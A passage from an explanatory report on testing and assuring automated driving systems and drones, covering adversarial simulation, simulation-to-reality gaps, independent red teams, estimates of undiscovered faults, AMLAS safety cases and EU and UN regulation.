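where "crash" is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a sharp cut-in happens in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary drives and the adversary causes one in every 10. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as only a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 adversarial drives produce 20 such crashes, the estimate for ordinary traffic is

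(20 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 crash in 50,000 drives.

Training the adversary was hard because nearly all driving is uneventful, so little of the data was useful for training. The researchers removed the moments when no crash was near. In one comparison, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, gives another driver running a red light as an example of the kind of moment that remains.

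In a simple highway simulation, the method needed about 91,000 short drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. Ordinary simulated traffic needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. For 25-kilometre drives, the advantage was about 940-fold. The researchers then tested a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, on two tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million for ordinary traffic. They put the overall gain at between a thousand and a hundred thousand times.

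If these figures hold up, a company that changes its software every few weeks could repeat 156 track drives for every release, whereas it could never drive 275 million miles for each. But the speed-up applies only to crashes that the adversary can produce. Feng and colleagues varied the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but left weather, temporary roadworks and traffic rules for later, so their tests would not have revealed Waymo's trouble with closed lanes. Because the vehicles around the Lincoln were virtual, the track tests also gave little evidence about whether its sensors would have detected real ones.

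### A drone that ignored its pilot

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested Drone Response, software for search-and-rescue drones. The mission software and the autopilot each have their own modes, and a human pilot can intervene by radio. The researchers changed the mode at many points in a flight, sometimes with wind or satellite-navigation noise, and checked whether the drone responded correctly.

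The researchers ran 11,160 simulated tests on a copy of the software from January 2024. Seventy-seven failed, and the researchers grouped the failures into 11 kinds. Three of these kinds came from mistakes in the rules for judging the tests, which left eight apparent faults. Over the next 18 months, the developers found only one of the eight, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

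One fault could stop a pilot from taking control of the drone during take-off. The pilot's command failed every time in the first second, and in 65 per cent of runs between one and five seconds. After five seconds it always worked, so a tester who always waited six seconds would have missed the fault. The drone begins its take-off in one autopilot mode and then switches to another, and the command was reliable only in the second mode.

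The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the faults with a real drone, and four occurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to save it from crashing. The other two both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross, and the researchers blamed the simulator. If those two faults are not real, the developers had found one fault out of six, which is still a poor result for ordinary testing.

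### How many simulated failures are real

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulation error: false alarms, which are simulated failures that never happen in reality, and false confidence, which comes from real failures that the simulation misses. Of the 235 studies it reviews on the gap between simulation and reality, only 76 used full-size vehicles, and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Many of the others compared simulated images or trajectories with real ones, but a closer match does not establish that a simulated pass or failure will be repeated on the road.

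Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated tests with real ones in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They built a detailed virtual copy of a Californian test track and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They then ran selected cases on the real track with a dummy, and the car hit the dummy in one test. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes rebuilding two computer-generated scenarios on a closed road. A pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle in one, and a scooter sped up as the car turned left in the other.

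| Study | Vehicle | What happened in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Car | 62.5% of unsafe simulated cases were unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of safe ones were safe |
| *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* | Car | The car failed in 73.3% of 15 pedestrian runs and 60% of 15 scooter runs |
| Chambers and colleagues | Drone | 4 of 6 simulated faults occurred in flight |

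In the first and last of these studies, roughly two thirds of the simulated failures were real. The 2025 percentages instead measure how often the car failed when testers repeated a scenario, so they don't show how many other generated scenarios would have failed on the road.

These results show that searches find real faults as well as faults in the simulator, and a few track runs can distinguish the two. Cases that look safe in simulation but are unsafe in reality are more worrying, because testers seldom run safe-looking cases on the track. Suppose that a search produces 1,000 cases, of which 50 are unsafe in simulation, and that the 2020 percentages apply. About 31 of the 50 would be unsafe in reality, but so would more than 60 of the 950 that looked safe. The researchers chose their track cases deliberately, so the percentages may not apply this widely. Even so, a sensible team would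 spend part of its track time on cases that looked safe in simulation.

Basing test scenarios on real accidents makes them more believable. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a program that turns written failure records into simulations. Of its 20 scenarios, 17 fully matched the main features of the records. A limitation is that such a collection starts with failures that have already happened. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs simulated routes that have unusual obstacles and layouts with normal versions of the same routes. This isolates the effect of the unusual feature, though the paper does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

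### What makes a red team independent

A program can search millions of cases, but people decide what it searches for and what to do with the results. Even if the developer doesn't control a red team's scope, findings or pay, the team may achieve little without access to the real system and some power over its release.

| Condition | A workable arrangement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
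| Scope | The team chooses its own targets, including procedures and staff | The company offers only the parts it has already tested |
| Access | The team receives the exact release, its logs and a simulator | The team tests an old version or spends its budget guessing |
| Funding | A regulator sets the fee in advance and appoints the team | A team that finds embarrassing faults loses its next contract |
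| Publication | The team may publish after a fixed period for repairs | Regulators and other companies never learn of the fault |
| Power over release | A serious finding holds the release until a named official clears it | The company ships the software and promises to look into it |

The published searches had some of these conditions. None describes a power to hold back a release.

| Search | Connection between testers and developers | Were the findings new to the developers? |
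|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The testers belonged to the official validation team, and one had helped to create ACAS X | They already knew about the three-aircraft flaw |
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues | University researchers worked with an IEE engineer as co-author | All four failures that IEE examined were new |
| Chambers and colleagues | The testers belonged to the research group that built the software | Seven of the eight apparent faults were new |

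The testers of Drone Response were the least independent, yet they found a lot that the developers had missed because they used a different method. Independence may therefore matter less for finding faults than for choosing uncomfortable targets and making the results public. In the 2025 road test, for example, the researchers disguised the car in their photographs for commercial confidentiality, so the public cannot tell which car failed to react to a pedestrian in 11 of 15 runs.

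A red team can test software without seeing its source code. The FAA gave the ACAS X testers a compiled program, and that was enough to expose the coordination flaw. A robotaxi company could let a red team run its software on the company's own computers, as long as the team chose the scenarios and received complete results.

Austin's school district acted almost as an accidental red team for Waymo. It had its own cameras and could publish the footage without Waymo's approval, but it had no power to keep Waymo's cars off the road.

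### Targets besides the software

Many of the failures in earlier sections involved people, updates or emergency behaviour. A red team limited to the driving software would have missed the wrong answer from Michigan and the overloaded hotline in San Francisco.

Remote agents are fairly easy to test safely. The team can add recorded scenes with known answers to the agents' normal queue, including school buses whose lights are hard to see in low sun. The requests are simulated, so a wrong answer endangers nobody. By the rule of three, 300 such scenes without a wrong "no" would put the rate of wrong "no" answers below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The team should also test during the busiest hours, because an agent with ten seconds per request may make mistakes they would avoid with a minute.

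When searching for failures in an update, the team can compare the old and new releases. It can also interrupt an installation halfway, leave part of a simulated fleet on the old software and order a rollback. These tests check whether cars on different releases still work with each other and with servers that expect the new one.

Degraded modes should be tested the way Drone Response was. For a robotaxi, the team might cut the data link while the car is pulling over, or have a police officer take manual control just as the car starts looking for a place to stop. The team should vary the timing over the whole manoeuvre, since a command may fail only during the first second.

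Small errors can also make emergency procedures fail. A tester playing a firefighter could report a car blocking a hydrant but give one wrong digit of its number plate, and then measure how long the company takes to move it. The drills for fleet outages described earlier can include such tests.

The team will learn most by combining targets. A dirty camera, a new release and a slow remote agent may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. As in adaptive stress testing, the team should start with plausible combinations, investigating a fault that occurs in heavy rain on a busy evening before one that requires an earthquake and a forged police order. Tests with real vehicles also need someone who can stop them at once, as the Drone Response pilot's rescue showed.

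### Estimating what two teams missed

Suppose that two red teams examine the same release separately. One finds 30 faults and the other finds 24, of which 12 are on both lists. Together they have found

30 + 24 − 12 = 42 faults.

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark a first catch, release it and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Here, the second team found 12 of the first team's 30 faults, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the faults, its 24 faults imply a total of

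24 ÷ 0.4 = 60, or equivalently 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60.

About 18 faults would then remain unseen. This estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. A standard 95 per cent interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so the number unseen could range from almost none to more than 30. The estimate also depends on which findings are counted as the same fault. If three of the twelve matches were actually different faults with similar symptoms, the estimated total would rise to 30 × 24 ÷ 9 = 80.

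The calculation assumes that a fault found by the first team is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice, some faults are easy for everyone. Imagine a system with 40 easy faults, each of which either team has a 50 per cent chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, each of which either team has a 10 per cent chance of finding. On average, each team finds 20 easy faults and 10 hard ones. They share 10 easy faults and 1 hard one. The estimate is

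30 × 30 ÷ 11 ≈ 82,

but the system has 140 faults. The easy faults make the lists overlap heavily, so the teams' coverage looks better than it is.

Shared blind spots are a worse problem. If both teams use a simulator without roadworks, neither can find a fault that only roadworks trigger. Whether there are 40 such faults or 400, the teams would still find 30 and 24 faults, with 12 in common. The estimate of 60 therefore covers only faults that the teams had some chance of finding. Teams with the same training, tools or briefing from the developer are likely to share many blind spots.

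Teams with different tools and backgrounds help reduce the blind spots. But if one team attacks only the software and the other only the remote staff, their lists may not overlap, and the formula would divide by zero. A company that wants both a broad search and an estimate could give the teams one common target and let each choose additional targets.

The formula can give absurd results when the counts are small. The Drone Response testers found eight apparent faults, and the developers had found one of the same eight. The formula gives 8 × 1 ÷ 1 = 8 faults in all and none unseen, but a single match is too little evidence for that conclusion. A count of faults also gives a loose wire the same weight as a failure to stop for children. An estimate of 18 unseen faults is a good reason to keep searching or restrict the service, but it does not measure the danger to the public.

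### Cost and repairs

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) notes that one simulated drone flight can take several minutes. Its search program first tries each arrangement of obstacles in a cruder simulator that is about ten times faster. This saves time, but if the cruder simulator cannot represent a failure, the program may never try that arrangement in the better one.

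The program was an entry in a drone-testing competition that has run since 2024. The organisers score entries on how closely the drone passes obstacles and how much the tests differ from each other, according to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026). Without the second score, a search could use its whole budget finding the same failure repeatedly.

The published searches needed little computing. All the Drone Response tests took 248 hours on one desktop computer, or about 80 seconds each, and the rules for judging them took about six hours to write and another hour or two to correct. People and track time cost more. Each real drone flight needed two people, and the virtual copy of the Californian test track required hundreds of gigabytes of measurements. These costs are a weak reason not to search if a company already has a simulator and a test track.

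Ensuring that findings lead to repairs is harder. IEE's engineers could see how to change their priority rules, but a new rule that fixes one conflict may create another. In *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*, Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) studied how to repair such failures automatically, and noted that earlier work had mostly dealt with bugs in individual programs. However engineers make the repair, they should run the whole search again. Repeating only the failed test would show whether the car now handles that scene, but the car might still hit a slightly faster pedestrian.

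Some findings should not lead to a repair. ACAS X could prevent more of the near-collisions caused by sudden dives if it gave instructions earlier, but it would then interrupt many safe flights, and pilots might trust it less. Its designers can therefore reasonably accept a very rare failure. For every serious finding it decides not to fix, a company should have to record the reason, the person responsible and a review date. If the red team may publish that record, outsiders can tell whether the company accepted the fault deliberately or neglected it.

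## Putting the evidence into a safety case

Before a company releases new software, it may have covering arrays, replays, search results, monitor records and drill reports. This evidence does not cover every combination, but someone still has to decide whether the software may carry passengers. A safety case sets out how the evidence supports that decision. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and a rationale that connects the two. Engineers split each claim into sub-claims until evidence directly supports each sub-claim.

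### Arguing about combinations nobody tested

A test result covers only the combination that engineers tested, but an argument about how the system works can cover many more. For example, the rule that could have contained Waymo's school-bus fault could be built as an interlock that holds the brakes on while the cameras detect a stop arm. The interlock does not use the motion predictor's output, so it behaves the same way for every prediction, and engineers don't have to test it against each one. They still have to test what it depends on, such as detection of the stop arm in low sun, the link to the brakes, and anything that can override it.

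A company can also exclude combinations. If its cars never drive in snow, it doesn't need to argue that a new predictor is safe in snow, but it must show that the cars detect snow and stay out of it. For the remaining combinations it needs statistical evidence, which is weak for rare failures on a new release.

An argument of this kind falls short of proof because its assumptions may be wrong. For example, the claim that nothing can override the interlock may rest on a code review that overlooked remote assistance. The safety case should state such assumptions so that an assessor can challenge them.

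### AMLAS, from requirements to deployment

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for one learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The first two examples in the table below come from their guidance, and the rest are illustrations.

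| Stage | What engineers must establish | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on the component | From 50 metres away, it identifies pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position |
| 2. Requirements | What the model must achieve, in measurable terms | Each box it draws is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian |
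| 3. Data | What the training and test data must contain | Enough people at night, in wheelchairs and half hidden by parked cars |
| 4. Learning | Whether training has produced a suitable model | Engineers compare several networks and record why they chose one |
| 5. Verification | Whether the model meets its requirements on new inputs | It finds pedestrians in images that the training team never saw |
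| 6. Deployment | Whether it still meets the vehicle's requirements once installed | It works on the car's own computer, with a dirty lens |

Results from one stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. If the detector misses people in wheelchairs during verification, for example, the team may have to collect more images or rewrite a requirement.

The second stage is harder than it looks. A detector that drew no boxes would satisfy the example requirement about box sizes, so the team also needs a requirement about missed pedestrians. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a detector reads a road sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place. If the sign applies only to cars leaving a motorway, a car on the main carriageway may obey it and stop abruptly.

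For each stage, AMLAS provides a template argument that engineers complete with details of their own system. This saves work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. They also say they focus mainly on traditional learned components rather than generative models such as large language models. The method is therefore less suited to parts of Waymo's current software, including its vision-language model.

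### What AMLAS assumes about the whole system

AMLAS starts from safety requirements that other people have written for the vehicle. Its guidance assumes (A1.1) that the requirements allocated to the component are correct, and leaves the safety case for the whole system to justify this. Hawkins and colleagues are open about this division of labour, which is sensible, but an interaction failure can easily go unnoticed if the allocated requirements overlook the interaction.

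A hypothetical predictor must forecast when a stationary bus will leave, to within one second in 95 per cent of cases. A new version achieves 97 per cent, and its AMLAS safety case is complete. The car still drives past a stopped school bus because the planner responds to a slightly early forecast by moving the car out of the way. The predictor met its requirement, but the requirement gave early and late errors the same weight.

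AMLAS also lets engineers set lighter requirements for a learned component if another component or a person provides a backup. The component's safety case then depends on that backup. When Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, a safety case that relied on two operators would have become invalid, although the perception software had not changed.

York's companion guidance, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) summarises it as an iterative, eight-stage method that derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. SACE can therefore provide the support A1.1 needs. It applies to complex but known operating domains, so it should work best for conflicts that analysts can find in a description of the domain, such as a keep-clear zone outside a fire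 station.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working detector misses a pedestrian in fog. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, with the goal of shrinking both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, but a company can record how often its cars meet a hazard that was not on its list of known hazards. If that rate stays high, the list is still far from complete.

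*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 21448 and the older standard for hardware and software faults as insufficient for highly automated vehicles, so it adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a safety case that covers infrastructure and processes as well as the vehicle. Remote assistance and the update procedure therefore belong in the safety case, which makes it better suited to the failures in San Francisco and Austin than a case about the car alone.

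ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, came out in December 2024. While it was still in development, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that its scope emphasized arguing safety in an assurance case, the more general term for a safety case. In aviation at that time, NASA researchers considered assurance cases the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, but EASA's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them.

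### A fleet replaces its motion predictor

In an example modeled on Waymo's school-bus fault, an imaginary robotaxi company plans to replace predictor A with predictor B in August. Its top claim is: "Cars with predictor B are acceptably safe to carry passengers on the city's surface streets until the next release." The company defines "acceptably safe" as causing no more injuries per mile than competent human drivers and staying within a separate limit for each listed hazard. For school buses, the limit is passing an extended stop arm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters.

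| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged parts still work as before | Proof that their code is identical; earlier component tests | Engineers tuned the planner to A's errors, and it has never received forecasts like B's |
| B's forecasts do not bring existing rules into conflict | A side-by-side reading of the rules; pairwise tests; 3,000 replayed school-bus encounters; a search for scenes where only B fails | The tests leave out an internal state, such as "my car is blocking a bus" |
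| Monitoring will reveal a bad release early | Artificial incidents that trigger the alarm; a plan to update a few cars first | Schools are closed in August, so there is nothing to count |
| An interlock contains a wrong decision to pass a bus | 300 tests in which engineers force the planner to command a start | The interlock shares its cameras with B, or a remote agent can override it |
| The company can withdraw its cars quickly | An unannounced drill, timed from the alarm until the last car has parked | An executive can overrule the safety officer |

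Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. Some, such as a car driving past a stop arm, would show that a claim is false. Others are about the evidence. It may be faulty, like replays that end before the stop arm folds back, or it may not support the claim. For example, the proof that the planner's code is identical may be sound, but it does not show that the planner will behave as before. The company should answer each defeater with a repair, more evidence or a signed decision to accept the risk. It could answer the doubt about August by keeping most cars on predictor A until schools have been open for several weeks.

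The numbers for the interlock need particular care. Suppose that with B the planner never tries to pass the bus in 3,000 replays. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The interlock holds the car in all 300 forced tests, so its upper bound is 1 in 100. An optimistic engineer multiplies the two:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

This is well below the limit, but if low sun can make both the planner and the interlock fail, the combined rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.

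The company needs to know what share of the planner's own mistakes the interlock would miss. That share must be at most 10 per cent to reach 1 in 10,000. Testing the interlock on 30 genuine planner mistakes would support that limit if it caught them all. The replays contain no planner mistakes, so engineers must look for them with an adversarial search in simulation. The safety case then also needs evidence that low sun affects the simulated cameras as it affects real ones.

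### Evidence that expires

Predictor B makes some of the company's evidence out of date and leaves the rest valid.

| Evidence | After the change to predictor B |
|---|---|
| Tests of the brakes and sensor hardware | Still valid |
| Tests of the interlock | Valid if the release leaves perception and the interlock unchanged |
| The withdrawal drill | Valid while staff, procedures and fleet size stay similar |
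| Planner tests that used A's forecasts | Expired, although the planner is unchanged |
| Replays and searches run with A | Expired, but useful for comparison |
| Alarm limits based on A's usual incident rate | In need of review |
| Miles driven with A | Indirect evidence only |

The planner tests are the easiest to overlook, because a company that checks only which files have changed would keep them. Each piece of evidence should therefore list everything it depended on, including the software that supplied the inputs. When a component changes, a simple program can mark all the evidence that needs review. *ACCESS* (2024) develops this idea into a method that builds the system around an evolving assurance case and moves some of the assurance work from development into operation. It demonstrates the method on an autonomous underwater vehicle.

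### Observations that withdraw the claim

The company should decide before the release what would make it withdraw the top claim. If the cars really pass a stop arm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, the probability of one or more such events in the first 500 encounters is at most

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

If even one event occurs that early, the claim should therefore be withdrawn, and the cars should return to predictor A or stay off the road in school hours until engineers understand the cause. After 10,000 encounters, one event would be unsurprising, but at the permitted rate the probability of four or more would be only about 2 per cent.

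The interlock's interventions can provide an earlier warning. The replays suggested that the planner would wrongly try to pass at most 2 buses in 2,000 encounters. If the interlock has to hold a car back seven times in that many encounters, the sub-claim about conflicting rules is almost certainly false, even though every car stayed where it was. The company should not count these interventions as a success and carry on, because its argument depends on both the planner and the interlock being reliable.

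### Confirmation bias, paperwork and invented numbers

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four common criticisms of safety cases: guidance on building a good argument is lacking, the people writing them look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, the value of a safety case depends on the regulator's culture, and the method handles uncertainty poorly.

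The best-known example of the second problem is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. A safety case should reveal this kind of interaction failure, and the Nimrod had a recently completed one. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

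Robotaxi companies face a similar temptation. Someone who believes 271 million good miles already prove the cars are safe will not search hard for a conflict between two rules.

Numbers can make a weak argument look rigorous. If a top claim needs all five of its sub-claims and an assessor has 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the top claim is between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on how far the doubts overlap. If the doubts are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. But the original 95 per cent may be only an engineer's impression, and the result would then look more precise than the evidence justifies. Stating a specific gap in testing, such as that nobody has tested the interlock in low sun, is more useful than such a calculation.

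Independent assessment is the usual response to confirmation bias, but it helps only if the assessor has enough time, access and authority. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod's independent adviser too. Asking the assessor to look for defeaters is better than asking whether the document is adequate, because a reviewer can approve a document after a quick read but has to think about the system to name the five most likely ways for the claim to fail. The company could have the red team attack the argument as well as the software.

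Safety cases can also change as evidence arrives from operation. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of possible safety performance indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would therefore rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Because crashes are so rare, many of this indicator's alarms would still be false.

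### What authorities check in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer to show that its vehicle is safely controlled even in untested conditions that can occur in its operating domain. The manufacturer's analysis must cover interactions with other vehicle systems, lost connections and problems with remote operators. The vehicle may not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so low average risk would not make up for a higher risk around stopped school buses, for example.

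The checks are less demanding than the requirements. Authorities test vehicles on tracks and roads, but they only spot-check the safety argument. The required fault tests introduce a fault in one unit at a time, so they can miss a failure that requires faults in two units. One provision looks doubtful after Cruise's crash in San Francisco. Following an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. Cruise's car attempted a similar manoeuvre while a woman was underneath it. The regulation gives human life the highest priority elsewhere, but it would be better to require an explicit check for people under the vehicle.

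A manufacturer also needs a safety management system certificate, which is valid for up to three years. The EU has so far limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. It also requires the parking feature to interact safely with the vehicle's other automated features.

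The rules that the United Nations forum approved in June 2026 take two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States may adopt through their own procedures. It requires a valid safety case, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The accompanying guidance could be adopted in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

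Countries are already discussing changes. In papers from October listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment. It also raises possible requirements for vehicles that do not receive the remote support they expect, which was Waymo's problem in the San Francisco blackout. Japan points out that accidents involving end-to-end systems are hard to trace to a cause. The Netherlands proposes auditing how companies manage AI, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. That is practical for companies that update every few weeks, but it would leave the imaginary company to decide which evidence predictor B had made obsolete. An authority could keep some control by examining a few updates a year, chosen without notice. The working group's next session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, will cover safety cases and end-to-end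 systems, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after finding a defect. Consumer Reports (2026) warned the agency that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough, and asked that crash reports be accompanied by the number of miles driven. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, but the guidance will be voluntary.

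Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), written for the transport department, recommended that makers of low-speed automated vehicles submit safety case reports to the regulator, because the technology was changing too quickly for fixed approval tests. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

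### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is weak. Paterson and colleagues describe their use in aerospace, railways, defence and nuclear power as a success that led to their inclusion in standards. That suggests regulators and engineers value safety cases, but it doesn't show that they have saved lives. The 2018 study collected practitioners' views, which are also indirect evidence. Comparing accident rates fairly would be difficult, because serious accidents are rare and an industry that adopts safety cases usually changes its training, inspections and technology as well.

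Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment by planting ten interaction faults in a simulated software update and giving forty engineers the same test results. Half of the engineers would also receive a safety case that states its assumptions and defeaters. If this group found clearly more of the faults in the same time, companies would have some evidence that writing such a case is worth the effort. If it found fewer, perhaps because a persuasive document had reassured the engineers, regulators would need to know that before making safety cases compulsory.
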